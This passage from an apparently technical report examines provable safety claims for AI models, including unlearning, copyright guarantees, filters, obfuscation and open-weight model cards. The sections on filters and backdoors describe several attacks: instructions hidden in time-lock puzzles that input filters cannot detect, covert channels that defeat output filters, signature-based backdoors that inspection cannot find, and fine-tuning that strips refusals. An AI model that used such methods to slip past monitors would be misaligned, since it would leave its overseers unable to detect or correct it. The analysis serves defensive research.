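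A service that publishes one median and ignores every deletion request also satisfies the definition. The definition therefore can't replace a removal claim, but a developer could make both claims. For model weights, the simulator would have the original model and the forget set. An unlearning method that uses nothing else automatically satisfies the definition, because the simulator can run it. Many methods also fine-tune on the retain set, and if those documents are private, the treated model might reveal more about them than the original did.

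### Requests that respond to earlier models

People often ask for deletion because of what a published model has revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), defines unlearning for this case, and Chourasia and Shah state the definition in a slightly stronger form. After every request, the published result must be within (ε, δ) of what retraining on the current data would give, even if whoever makes the requests has seen all the earlier results.

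Chourasia and Shah prove that this doesn't protect the deleted records. They construct a method that matches retraining exactly, and a rule for choosing requests. Someone who knows the rule can identify the record deleted by the i-th request from the next published result alone, with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3) for i above 3, which is more than 99 per cent for the tenth request. As in their example of a model that is the sum of its data, other people's requests depended on the deleted record. Retraining removes that record, but which other records are missing still reveals what it was.

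This matters less for a removal claim than for privacy, because a pattern of absences may reveal that a document was once in the data but will rarely reveal what the document explained.

Hidden memory carried from one release to the next is a more general danger. Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can satisfy the definition for every single release, with arbitrarily small ε, and still reveal a deleted record over many releases. For instance, a developer might secretly keep one bit of a deleted record and publish with each new model a random bit that matches it 54 per cent of the time. If the model were retrained without the record, the published bit would match half the time, so each release is within ε = 0.1. But after 1,000 releases, an observer who guesses the bit published most often will be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

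No bound on a single release can prevent this, because ε adds up across releases. If each of m releases is within (ε, δ) of its reference whatever came before, the whole series is within (mε, mδ). Here that allows a total ε of 100, which excludes nothing. For small ε, the theorem by Kairouz and colleagues gives a bound that grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of m. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1, it lowers the total ε from 10 to about 5.3 and adds 0.00001 to the total δ, but 5.3 is still a weak guarantee.

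Chourasia and Shah's remedy is to forbid hidden memory and to compare the result with one from a procedure that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. They prove that a method meets this standard if it protects deleted records to level ε_dd when requests ignore earlier results, and protects the remaining records with differential privacy to level ε_dp. If the requests depend on p earlier results, the total is

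ε_dd + p × ε_dp.

These values of ε limit the Rényi divergence, a different measure of the distance between distributions, so they aren't interchangeable with the earlier ones. If ε_dd is 0.1 and ε_dp is 0.5, the total rises to 5.1 when requests are chosen in response to ten earlier models. Chourasia and Shah also show that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary, because otherwise requests can copy information about one record into the pattern of the others.

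Cohen, Kohen and colleagues object that this definition rules out exact sums and public bulletin boards, and that it applies to each release separately. For example, a method could publish a random string s, then publish s ⊕ x when someone deletes record x. Each string is random on its own, but anyone who has both can compute x. A developer who publishes a series of models therefore needs a bound for the whole series, and should state how many releases that bound covers.

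### Near access-freeness: a bound in bits

A guarantee for single answers can fail in the same way over a conversation. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness to limit how far a model's outputs can draw on any one copyrighted work. For each work C, they take a "safe" reference model that trained without access to it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

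p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

The same inequality holds for any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to C. Adding 1 to k doubles the permitted probability. If the safe model would reproduce a paragraph by accident with probability 2^−300, a model with k = 20 does so with probability at most 2^−280. A prompt can make any model copy, for instance by including the text and asking for it back, but then the safe model copies too.

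One way to build such a model is to split the data so that each work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and these are then scaled up to sum to 1. If the smaller probabilities sum to 1/4, the scaling multiplies them by 4, so k is 2 for that prompt. The model trained on the half without C serves as the safe one.

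Vyas and colleagues point out that the guarantee concerns outputs, not weights, so a network that stored its whole training set could satisfy it as long as it never produced the text. The suppression claim also concerns outputs, but this guarantee applies in only one direction and limits a ratio instead of a difference. They also argue that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright, which protects a particular expression and not the ideas behind it. That is reasonable for a novel, but the definition is poorly suited to dangerous knowledge. If the safe model guesses evenly among 1,000 possible answers, k = 10 allows the treated model to give the right one every time.

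### Copying by many prompts, and the clean room

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that near access-free models can still allow users to copy their training data word for word. For example, take k = 1 and a safe model that answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. A second model stores the training data as a string of bits and answers the prompt "17" with bit 17. It gives the correct bit with probability 1, and the safe model does so with probability 1/2. The ratio is 2¹, the most that k = 1 allows, so the second model satisfies the definition. A user can reassemble the entire dataset by asking for each bit in turn. For smaller k, the answers are only slightly biased towards the correct bits, but the user can still recover them by repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer.

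Cohen's other attack needs only one prompt and uses the version of the guarantee in which k may depend on the prompt, as it does for the model built from two halves. Suppose the prompt describes a work's ideas. The model trained on one half always responds with the work's full text, while the other would produce that text with probability 10^−30. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since the smaller probability is zero for every other text, the combined model returns the work's full text with probability 1. The prompt need not contain any of the work's wording.

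These models are built to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. But the attacks show that the definition can't support a general claim. He calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed user, who knows only the ideas of a work, can get copyrighted text out of the model whatever dataset it was trained on. Such a user can't be to blame, because nobody could know the text of every possible dataset in advance.

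His alternative compares whole interactions, in which a user may send any number of prompts, edit the answers, and produce a work. In the real world, the model has trained on the full dataset, while in the "clean room" it has trained on the dataset without the protected work C or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every C, the probability that in C's clean room they would copy C, or any other protected work absent from the data, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies in the real world with probability at most κ. The coin-toss model fails this test because a user who reads out its bits copies a great deal in the real world, despite copying nothing in the clean room.

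Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if no more than one item in the dataset derives from any one protected work. The probability of copying is then at most about

e^ε × β × N,

where N is the number of protected works to which the dataset gives access. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, someone who accepts a 10 per cent risk needs β to be about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives roughly one in a million for the same example, which is more than the formula allows.) He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even this modest protection is near the limit.

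A developer worried about dangerous capabilities can't restrict the guarantee to blameless users, since attackers are the users who matter. The more useful feature of Cohen's definition is that it applies to the outcome of everything the user does. The removal claim already shares this feature, and so does the suppression claim, up to its query limit.

### Why a check on each answer is not enough

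Models or answers that are each safe alone can produce a harmful result together. The refusal claim permits this because its harm predicate H is applied to each exchange separately. Suppose two rules for whole conversations both permit every individual answer, but only one forbids a certain pair of answers. No predicate on single exchanges can distinguish these rules, however accurate it is.

Villa and colleagues describe the same limit in Conseca, which checks each action an AI agent proposes against a policy but doesn't check the actions as a sequence. A specifier could instead give H the whole conversation and let the ideal wrapper keep a record of what it has already answered, as Canetti's functionalities can. This covers one user with one account, but not someone who divides the questions among several accounts or companies, because no single wrapper then receives them all.

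### Joining a generator and a filter

One composition theorem does apply directly to AI systems. Villa and colleagues consider a generator that proposes an answer and a filter that checks it. If the filter rejects the answer, the system returns an empty one. The requirement φ has two parts, φ₁ and φ₂, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. The generator has to satisfy φ₂, and the filter has to judge φ₁ correctly. By the theorem, if both components are complete and secure for their own tasks, the combined system is complete and secure for φ.

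The proof adds up the ways to fail. Suppose that without an attacker the filter is right with probability p₁ and the generator with probability p₂. The combined system is then right with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If attacks raise their failure rates by at most ε₁ and ε₂, the system fails under attack with probability at most

(1 − p₁ + ε₁) + (1 − p₂ + ε₂).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.98 and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.05, the system is right at least 96 per cent of the time without an attacker and fails at most 14 per cent of the time with one. These bounds hold even if the two components don't fail independently.

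The published proof sketch also seems to need a premise that the theorem doesn't list, namely that φ accepts an empty answer whenever the filter is right to reject the proposed one. Suppose the generator gives a helpful but harmful answer and the filter correctly rejects it. Neither component has made a mistake, but the user gets an empty answer. If φ counts this unhelpful answer as a failure, a perfect generator and a perfect filter can make a system that always fails on some prompts. The premise is sensible for refusals, but the specifier has to include it.

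The premise about the filter is the hardest to meet, because the filter must judge correctly even when an attacker has chosen the prompt to make the generator disguise its answer. Villa and colleagues expect the filter to need about as much complexity as the generator, and there are theoretical limits on what filters can catch. Nobody can compute φ, so a developer can estimate p₁ and ε₁ only from examples that people have judged, and these estimates are uncertain.

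The theorem also doesn't cover some attacks. The predicate ψ cancels trivial wins, and a win that it cancels for either component is also cancelled for the whole system. For example, if an attacker poisons the generator's training data and then asks for the poisoned answer, this may count as a trivial win against the generator. The attack then wouldn't count against the whole system either, even if the developer added the filter to stop exactly that attack.

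Combining guarantees is also harder when the attacker's computing budget is a specific number. The proof turns an attack on the system into an attack on the filter by having the attacker build the generator. Turning it into an attack on the generator may require the attacker to train the filter. Both steps count as "efficient" in theory, but they could take more computation than the attack itself. A developer who wants a bound against attackers with one exaFLOP of computing would need a filter that is secure against attackers with that much computing plus enough to train the generator.

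These premises are most realistic for a narrow task on the developer's own servers, where people can agree on what counts as harmful and the filter checks every answer. They don't hold for released weights, because someone who downloads the system can run the generator without the filter.

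## What can be proved, and from which assumptions

Existing unlearning certificates rely on random noise and hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Most cryptographic proofs instead assume that certain problems are hard to solve. A ciphertext usually contains everything needed to work out the message, but doing so without the key would take far too long. If a treated model could hide a capability in this way, a developer could release its weights safely even though the capability was still in them.

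### What a reduction would need

For the bilingual model, a proof by reduction would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number.
2. Find a way to turn any such number into the weights of a treated model, so that nobody could tell these weights from ones the developer would release.
3. Suppose that an attacker could recover Korean from treated models more often than the claim permits.
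4. Run this attacker on the weights from step 2, and use its success to find the factors.

If nobody can find the factors, no such attacker exists. The difficulty lies in step 2. A cryptographer builds the hard problem into a scheme, usually by drawing a random key and keeping it secret. Ordinary training doesn't build one in, and nobody has shown that undoing an intervention is as hard as any recognised hard problem.

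There is also a general reason to doubt that relearning could be hard in the cryptographic sense. The original model learned Korean through an efficient algorithm, and an attacker with enough text and computing power can run the same algorithm.

A developer can still add a hard problem deliberately, as in this new example. Suppose the developer releases the English-only model R with a file that contains the original model's weights, encrypted with a key that nobody kept. A simulator that has only R can attach an encryption of zeros instead. If an attacker passed the Korean test more often with the real file, the attack would distinguish the two encryptions, which secure encryption rules out. The removal claim therefore holds, even though the release contains all of the original model's Korean. But nobody can use the encrypted file. Refusal is harder to protect, because the protected part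 of the model must keep answering harmless requests.

### Why poisoned training data hides no secrets

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common kind of training cannot give a backdoor cryptographic hardness. In the paper's setting, an attacker plants a backdoor by labelling training examples according to a secret rule, which determines the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. If training succeeds, the model has learned to apply the rule to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So the attacker can't use such training to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

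Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly under the easy rule. The defenders' models classified 85 to 93 per cent correctly, so secrecy alone didn't make the easy rule hard to recover. Under the hard rule, both sides did no better than chance on new lists. The attackers' models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

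The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. It also applies only if the secret reaches the model through the labels. Someone who writes the weights directly, or tampers with the random numbers used in training, can still hide a secret.

### Refusal in released weights

The refusal claim covers only query access. A developer who releases weights might want to go further and claim that nobody can learn more from the weights than from sending prompts to the ideal wrapper W. For every efficient adversary A there would have to be an efficient simulator S such that

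|Pr[A(weights of T) = 1] − Pr[S = 1 when it can only query W]| ≤ g.

Here the adversary and the simulator each answer a yes-or-no question with 1 or 0. Cryptographers call this condition virtual black-box obfuscation, though its application to refusal is new. Such an obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job, but its code reveals nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a 2001 conference paper) proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

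Their proof uses the fact that someone who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input. Take two secret strings of 128 bits, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone with the code of both can run D on C and get 1, which distinguishes C from a program that always outputs zeros, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code. Someone who can only send queries can't tell the two apart unless they guess one of the secrets, with a chance of about 2^−128 per attempt.

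Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program. They also deal with programs that accept only fixed-length inputs. The scrambled code may be too long to use as an input to these programs, but the attacker can work through it one step at a time on encrypted data.

The result still holds if the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original with high probability on each input. Assuming factoring is hard, it also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like the simplest artificial neuron, so restricting obfuscation to shallow neural networks doesn't avoid the result.

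However, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program in such a class. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation is possible for some useful restricted class. Nobody has shown that a language model with a harm predicate behaves like C and D. A developer can't rely on a general-purpose obfuscator, but might still find a proof for a particular kind of model.

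Barak and colleagues also note that if someone can reconstruct a program exactly from its answers to queries, publishing the reconstructed code reveals nothing new. This suggests a way to release a refusing model, first proposed in this report. The developer keeps the original model and the wrapper private, and trains a student from fresh random weights on the wrapper's answers, including its refusals. A simulator with query access to the wrapper can send the same prompts, train its own student and run any attack on it, including fine-tuning. The student therefore meets the condition above exactly, without assuming that any computational problem is hard.

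Under this guarantee, the simulator needs as many queries as the developer used, possibly billions, so the student may reveal anything that those permitted answers reveal together. The developer must also choose the prompts without using secrets from the original model. The student only approximates the wrapper, so it may be less useful, and it may learn from any harmful answer that the harm predicate misses. An attacker can probably train away the student's refusals as well, but the student was never trained on the forbidden answers.

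### Obfuscation for programs that behave identically

Barak and colleagues also define a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their theorem doesn't rule out. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by replacing each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size and behavior. Cryptographers have since proposed constructions that are efficient in the theoretical sense, but none is practical for a program as large as a language model.

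This definition offers limited help with refusal, because it doesn't specify what either program's code reveals, but it would be surprisingly powerful for removal. The combined model discussed earlier has exactly R's outputs, but fails the removal claim because it still contains the original model O, multiplied by zero. Suppose the developer pads R to the same size as the combined model and obfuscates both. If attackers passed the Korean test more often with one obfuscated model than with the other, the test would distinguish the two, which the definition rules out. The obfuscated combined model would therefore satisfy the removal claim for efficient attackers, provided the simulator has time to obfuscate R.

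This argument, also new, requires the two models to agree on every possible prompt, because indistinguishability obfuscation gives no guarantee for programs that differ on even one input. The copying model that Lee and colleagues trained came close to R's outputs but did not match them exactly.

### Filters that have less time than the model

The wrapper also assumes that something can compute the harm predicate. In a system that runs on the developer's servers, this is often a filter, usually a smaller model that checks prompts or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can compute the predicate.

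Their main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to open. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else seems to have to do the squarings one after another. For instance, if n = 5 × 11 = 55 and r = 2, ten squarings give the remainder of 2^1024, which is 16. Someone who knows the factors can subtract multiples of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 from the exponent and get the same remainder from 2^24.

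For input filters, the construction locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle and makes the result look like random data. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose words, and replacing those numbers with this data produces an innocent-looking prompt. The target model is built to recover the data, open the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. If the user and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, similar constructions without time-lock puzzles defeat every efficient filter, including slower ones.

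For output filters, Ball and colleagues introduce a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can compute. They show that for any model, there is a modified model and a harm measure for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail. This result assumes that a watermark, a hidden mark that shows which model wrote a text, can survive a certain class of edits. A hidden instruction can then survive those edits too, so a filter limited to them can't reliably remove the instruction.

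Ball, Gluch and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Llama Guard let through 34 per cent of the prompts in plain form and 66 to 88 per cent when they were disguised with simple codes. ShieldGemma let through 79 per cent in plain form and 78 to 92 per cent in code. These results show that the filters were bad at recognising coded text, but they are weak evidence for the theorem, because a program can undo simple codes with little computation, whereas the theorem concerns puzzles that no fast filter can solve.

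Ball and colleagues prove that no filter with little computing time and no view of the model's internals can work for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their proofs use models built to defeat filters, and they acknowledge that the behaviour is contrived. A developer may know enough about how its own model was trained to rule such behaviour out. A refusal claim that relies on a filter should still name the model and state how much computing the filter gets.

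### The dispute about the harm measure

Villa and colleagues object to the theorem about output filters. Its proof constructs the modified model and the harm measure together, so that the model can hide a message in its answers and the measure can detect it. Villa and colleagues call this a covert channel and argue that it contradicts their completeness condition, which requires a system to behave well when nobody attacks it.

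The harm measure is artificial. A regulator would normally decide what counts as harm before seeing the model, and the theorem doesn't show that filters fail for a measure fixed in advance. To defeat every efficient filter, the proof also uses a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to open than the model takes to run. No real user could open it either, so the hidden message could hardly do any harm. A shorter puzzle would be more realistic, since a user might open in a week what a filter couldn't open in a second. If the puzzle contained a weapon recipe, any sensible standard would count the answer as harmful.

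The two theorems are compatible despite the conflict with completeness. Villa and colleagues prove that a generator and a filter can be combined safely, assuming the filter judges harm correctly. Ball and colleagues show that for some models and measures, no efficient filter does. A system that fails the completeness condition for this reason is an example of the problem Ball and colleagues identify. No filter can compute Villa and colleagues' own standard, the predicate φ, either.

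The objection doesn't apply to input filters. In that construction, ordinary prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the system can pass a completeness test based on ordinary use and fail only when an attacker writes the prompt.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a regulator can fail to settle such questions by inspecting the model, even in principle. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model, but can secretly get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

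One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if so, determines the output. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone with the weights can't do this, although they might notice the extra component. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

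Another construction hides a backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The company replaces those weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems of the kind used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a different type of one-layer network, based on another hard problem. But these networks are far simpler than language models, and developers normally train every layer. In his 2025 talk, Vaikuntanathan still listed classifier backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights as an open problem. His definition also requires the backdoor to be hard to use without the key.

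The signature construction shows that the suppression claim is ambiguous. Suppose a treated model answers in Korean only if the prompt contains a valid signature. The model passes if the claim covers only distinguishers chosen before the developer draws the key, because none of them has a realistic chance of producing a signature. But it fails if the claim also covers distinguishers chosen afterwards, since one of them has the key built in. Someone who doesn't trust the developer should choose the second reading and state that the adversary may know every random choice the developer made.

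Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent never changes. The new network is redundant enough that altering any single weight has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Its recovery time under plain gradient descent would be infinite, but, as with rescaled weights, an attacker who understood the construction could probably undo it.

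An alternative to inspecting the model is for the trainer to prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. Someone else must supply the random numbers, or several parties must generate them together, because tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. For data filtering, such a proof would directly support a removal claim, because if T provably came from the procedure that defines R, the two models have the same distribution and there is no gap to bound. However, producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof also can't show that the filter caught every dangerous document.

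### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs. The method develops an older idea for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs cause errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user chooses a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, then runs it again to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, and a majority vote over 101 rounds is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

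The same approach works against a backdoor if the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for other, random inputs. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on the inputs it cares about, but corrupting them on a large share of random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate. The paper proves guarantees for three classes of problem.

| What the correct answers resemble | What the defender obtains | Guarantee |
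|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete new model | It has almost the same distribution as a clean model |
| A linear function | One answer at a time | With high probability, the answer is within a set distance of a clean model's |
| A polynomial in several variables | One answer at a time | The same kind of guarantee as for linear functions |

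The defender needs only query access. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, which the defender can check, but they do assume that the true answers have one of these simple forms. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no secure method works for every distribution of data.

Language models don't obviously have this kind of structure. Nobody knows how to work out the right reply to a question from the replies to random, unrelated prompts. Vaikuntanathan sees a possible starting point in recent findings about the probabilities that language models assign to continuations of a text. For one story opening, these probabilities were close to a weighted combination of the probabilities for several nonsense phrases. But this regularity is in a model's predictions, and a defence would also need the right answers to follow it.

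Even a defence that worked for language models would not provide removal, because it corrects wrong answers, while a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability is worried about correct ones. Applied to the bilingual model, it would preserve good Korean. To use it for removal, the developer would have to treat R's answers as the correct ones and show that they have the required structure.

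Kaneko also describes a game by Christiano and colleagues in which the defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. An efficient defence exists whenever the possible functions are efficiently learnable. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. Such obfuscation could turn exact suppression into removal, but it would therefore also help attackers hide backdoors.

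### Looking for new hard problems

Vaikuntanathan argues that applying cryptography to machine learning will require new hard problems, and gives an example from image matching. An embedding network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. An attacker may try to find two unrelated images with nearly identical lists, for instance to make an innocent photo match a banned one.

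Vaikuntanathan and colleagues add a second stage that compresses the list by multiplying it by a random matrix. They restrict the lists to whole numbers within a fixed range, since otherwise an attacker could easily find two different lists that the matrix maps to the same point. They conjecture that, with this restriction, nobody can efficiently find two lists that the matrix brings much closer together than it should. The usual assumptions, including those about lattices, aren't enough to prove this. The evidence so far is a proof that one class of algorithms fails to find such a pair.

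If the conjecture is true, the second stage has a kind of guarantee that trained weights lack. But the hardness comes from a matrix that the designers draw at random, and the learned first stage still has to rely on tests. The matrix can also hide a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan describes a way to generate a matrix together with a secret pair of lists that the matrix maps very close together. Matrices made this way are distributed so similarly to honest random ones that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do barely better than guessing which kind they had. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to trust whoever drew the matrix, or take part in drawing it.

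## Judging published safety claims, with a worked specification

Nobody has proved a removal claim for a large language model, so anyone deciding whether to trust a released model has to judge claims that rest on tests. They can fill in the template from what the developer has published and see which entries stay blank. Vague claims can also fail without anyone noticing until someone writes down a definition.

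### A claim that had no definition

Some developers want to let users run a model on their own computers without giving them its original weights. TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, replaces some of the weights with transformed numbers that give nearly the same outputs but can make the model up to eight times slower. Its designers meant to keep the original weights secret and claimed that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the released version. They tested its accuracy and speed but never defined what an attacker would have to do to break it.

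*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives three definitions as games. In each, a challenger trains a model and gives the adversary a transformed version of it.

| Game | The adversary wins if it can |
|---|---|
| Weight recovery | Produce weights within a stated distance of the originals |
| Efficient inference | Match the released version's answer to a random input with less computing than that version needs |
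| Indistinguishability | Tell which of two original models, trained on the same data, the released version came from |

Yang and colleagues prove, under conditions on the resources an attack needs, that a scheme secure in either of the last two games is also secure against weight recovery. Preventing weight recovery is therefore the least demanding standard, and they warn that meeting it would not rule out practical attacks. TaylorMLP did not meet it, because the published numbers contained enough information to work out the original weights. In each of six models, the researchers recovered more than 99.7 per cent of the protected weights to within 1 per cent, at an estimated cost of no more than 22 US cents.

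The indistinguishability game has a flaw that Yang and colleagues don't discuss. A useful scheme must preserve the original model's outputs, so an adversary who has both originals can send the same prompts to them and to the released model, then see which original the released model agrees with. Unless the two originals behave almost identically, every useful scheme fails. As in Brimhall and colleagues' unlearning game, the adversary can win by working out where a model came from.

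Even a scheme that prevented weight recovery would mainly protect the developer's property. A slower model can still answer dangerous questions.

### Four claims from open-weight releases

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a similar model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to stop the model refusing and to improve its biology and hacking skills. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the modified model stayed below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help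 in creating a known biological threat.

Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offered. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) bases a similar conclusion on internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do.

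Swiss universities and a national computing centre led the development of Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on "abliterated" versions, whose weights the testers had edited to stop them refusing. The testers aimed "to confirm the absence of dangerous capabilities" regardless of the model's safety training.

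The fourth claim comes from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta tested a programming model with 32 billion parameters and found no catastrophic risk beyond that of the existing AI ecosystem.

The table fills in the template for each claim.

| Entry | gpt-oss | Inkling | Apertus 1.5 | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | **Given:** data filtering, about half as much of some biology data, refusal training | **Partly:** unspecified mitigations; filtering is only a possibility | **Given:** published data and alignment training | **Missing:** the claim concerns the model as a whole |
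| Claim | **Given:** below "High"; no substantial advance on public models | **Partly:** no "material uplift" | **Partly:** no weapon information beyond the web | **Partly:** no additional catastrophic risk |
| Reference | **Given:** three public models and OpenAI's o3 | **Partly:** existing open-weight models | **Partly:** web search, with no date | **Given:** three named public models |
| Access and budget | **Given:** weights, expert skills, millions of dollars | **Partly:** fine-tuning, with no budget | **Partly:** edited weights, then prompts; number of attempts missing | **Given:** prompts and tools; ten attempts per hacking task; no fine-tuning |
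| Permitted tests | **Given:** named biology and hacking tests | **Partly:** subjects and testers | **Partly:** conversations in five languages | **Given:** named public and private tests |
| Bound | **Missing:** scores, but no limit | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing:** scores, but no limit |
| Utility clause | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Conditions of use | **Partly:** a warning about successive releases | **Partly:** advice to add filters | **Partly:** an acceptable-use policy | **Partly:** the "current" ecosystem |

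None of the four developers says in advance how large a difference would be too large. All four compare their model mainly with what the public already has, so their claims are about the effect of a release, not about whether an intervention worked.

Wallace and colleagues do report one result that bears on an intervention, the reduction of biology data in gpt-oss's training. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without this reduction and performed about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks. After refusal removal, the two models also performed about equally well on biology. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect on biology performance, although the models may have differed in other ways.

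### What each claim supports

OpenAI's claim has the best support because its researchers attacked gpt-oss with more skill and money than most attackers have. They did not fine-tune the three public models they compared it with, which was a cautious choice because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored on average about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Some of that lead might disappear if someone fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 too.

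A reader should check which version of gpt-oss each sentence describes. According to the model card, another public model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. In the study, that finding applies to gpt-oss without a browser and before the malicious fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models. Wallace and colleagues reasonably describe the added risk as small, but the model card's sentence alone would suggest there was none.

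The hacking results are less informative about future models. Fine-tuning barely helped, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. But the researchers attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which developers have good reason to fix.

OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. Because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data, OpenAI decided that the worst-case findings also applied to the new models. This is plausible, since the original study already assumed an attacker could do far more training than this fine-tuning involved, but the same attacks might affect the new models differently. A developer whose safety claim covers later versions should state how much further training the claim allows.

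Thinking Machines Lab's claim is much harder to check, because the company gives no scores or computing budget for its fine-tuning study, and "material" could mean one percentage point or twenty. The company did consider whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores can miss. It also calls its account a high-level framework and promises a more detailed one.

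The company hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, for instance by filtering the training data, and cites *Deep Ignorance* as early evidence. But it presents this as an open research question. It warns that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning, and that there may be no clean line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge. The model card says only that data curation "may include" filtering for safety. The Inkling release therefore does not amount to a removal claim.

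The published refusal scores are more specific. Inkling scored 78.0 per cent on the adversarial prompts of the FORTRESS benchmark and 95.9 per cent on its benign prompts. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports 71.6 and 96.9 per cent for the smaller model. The benign prompts test completeness, but all four scores describe only the unaltered models.

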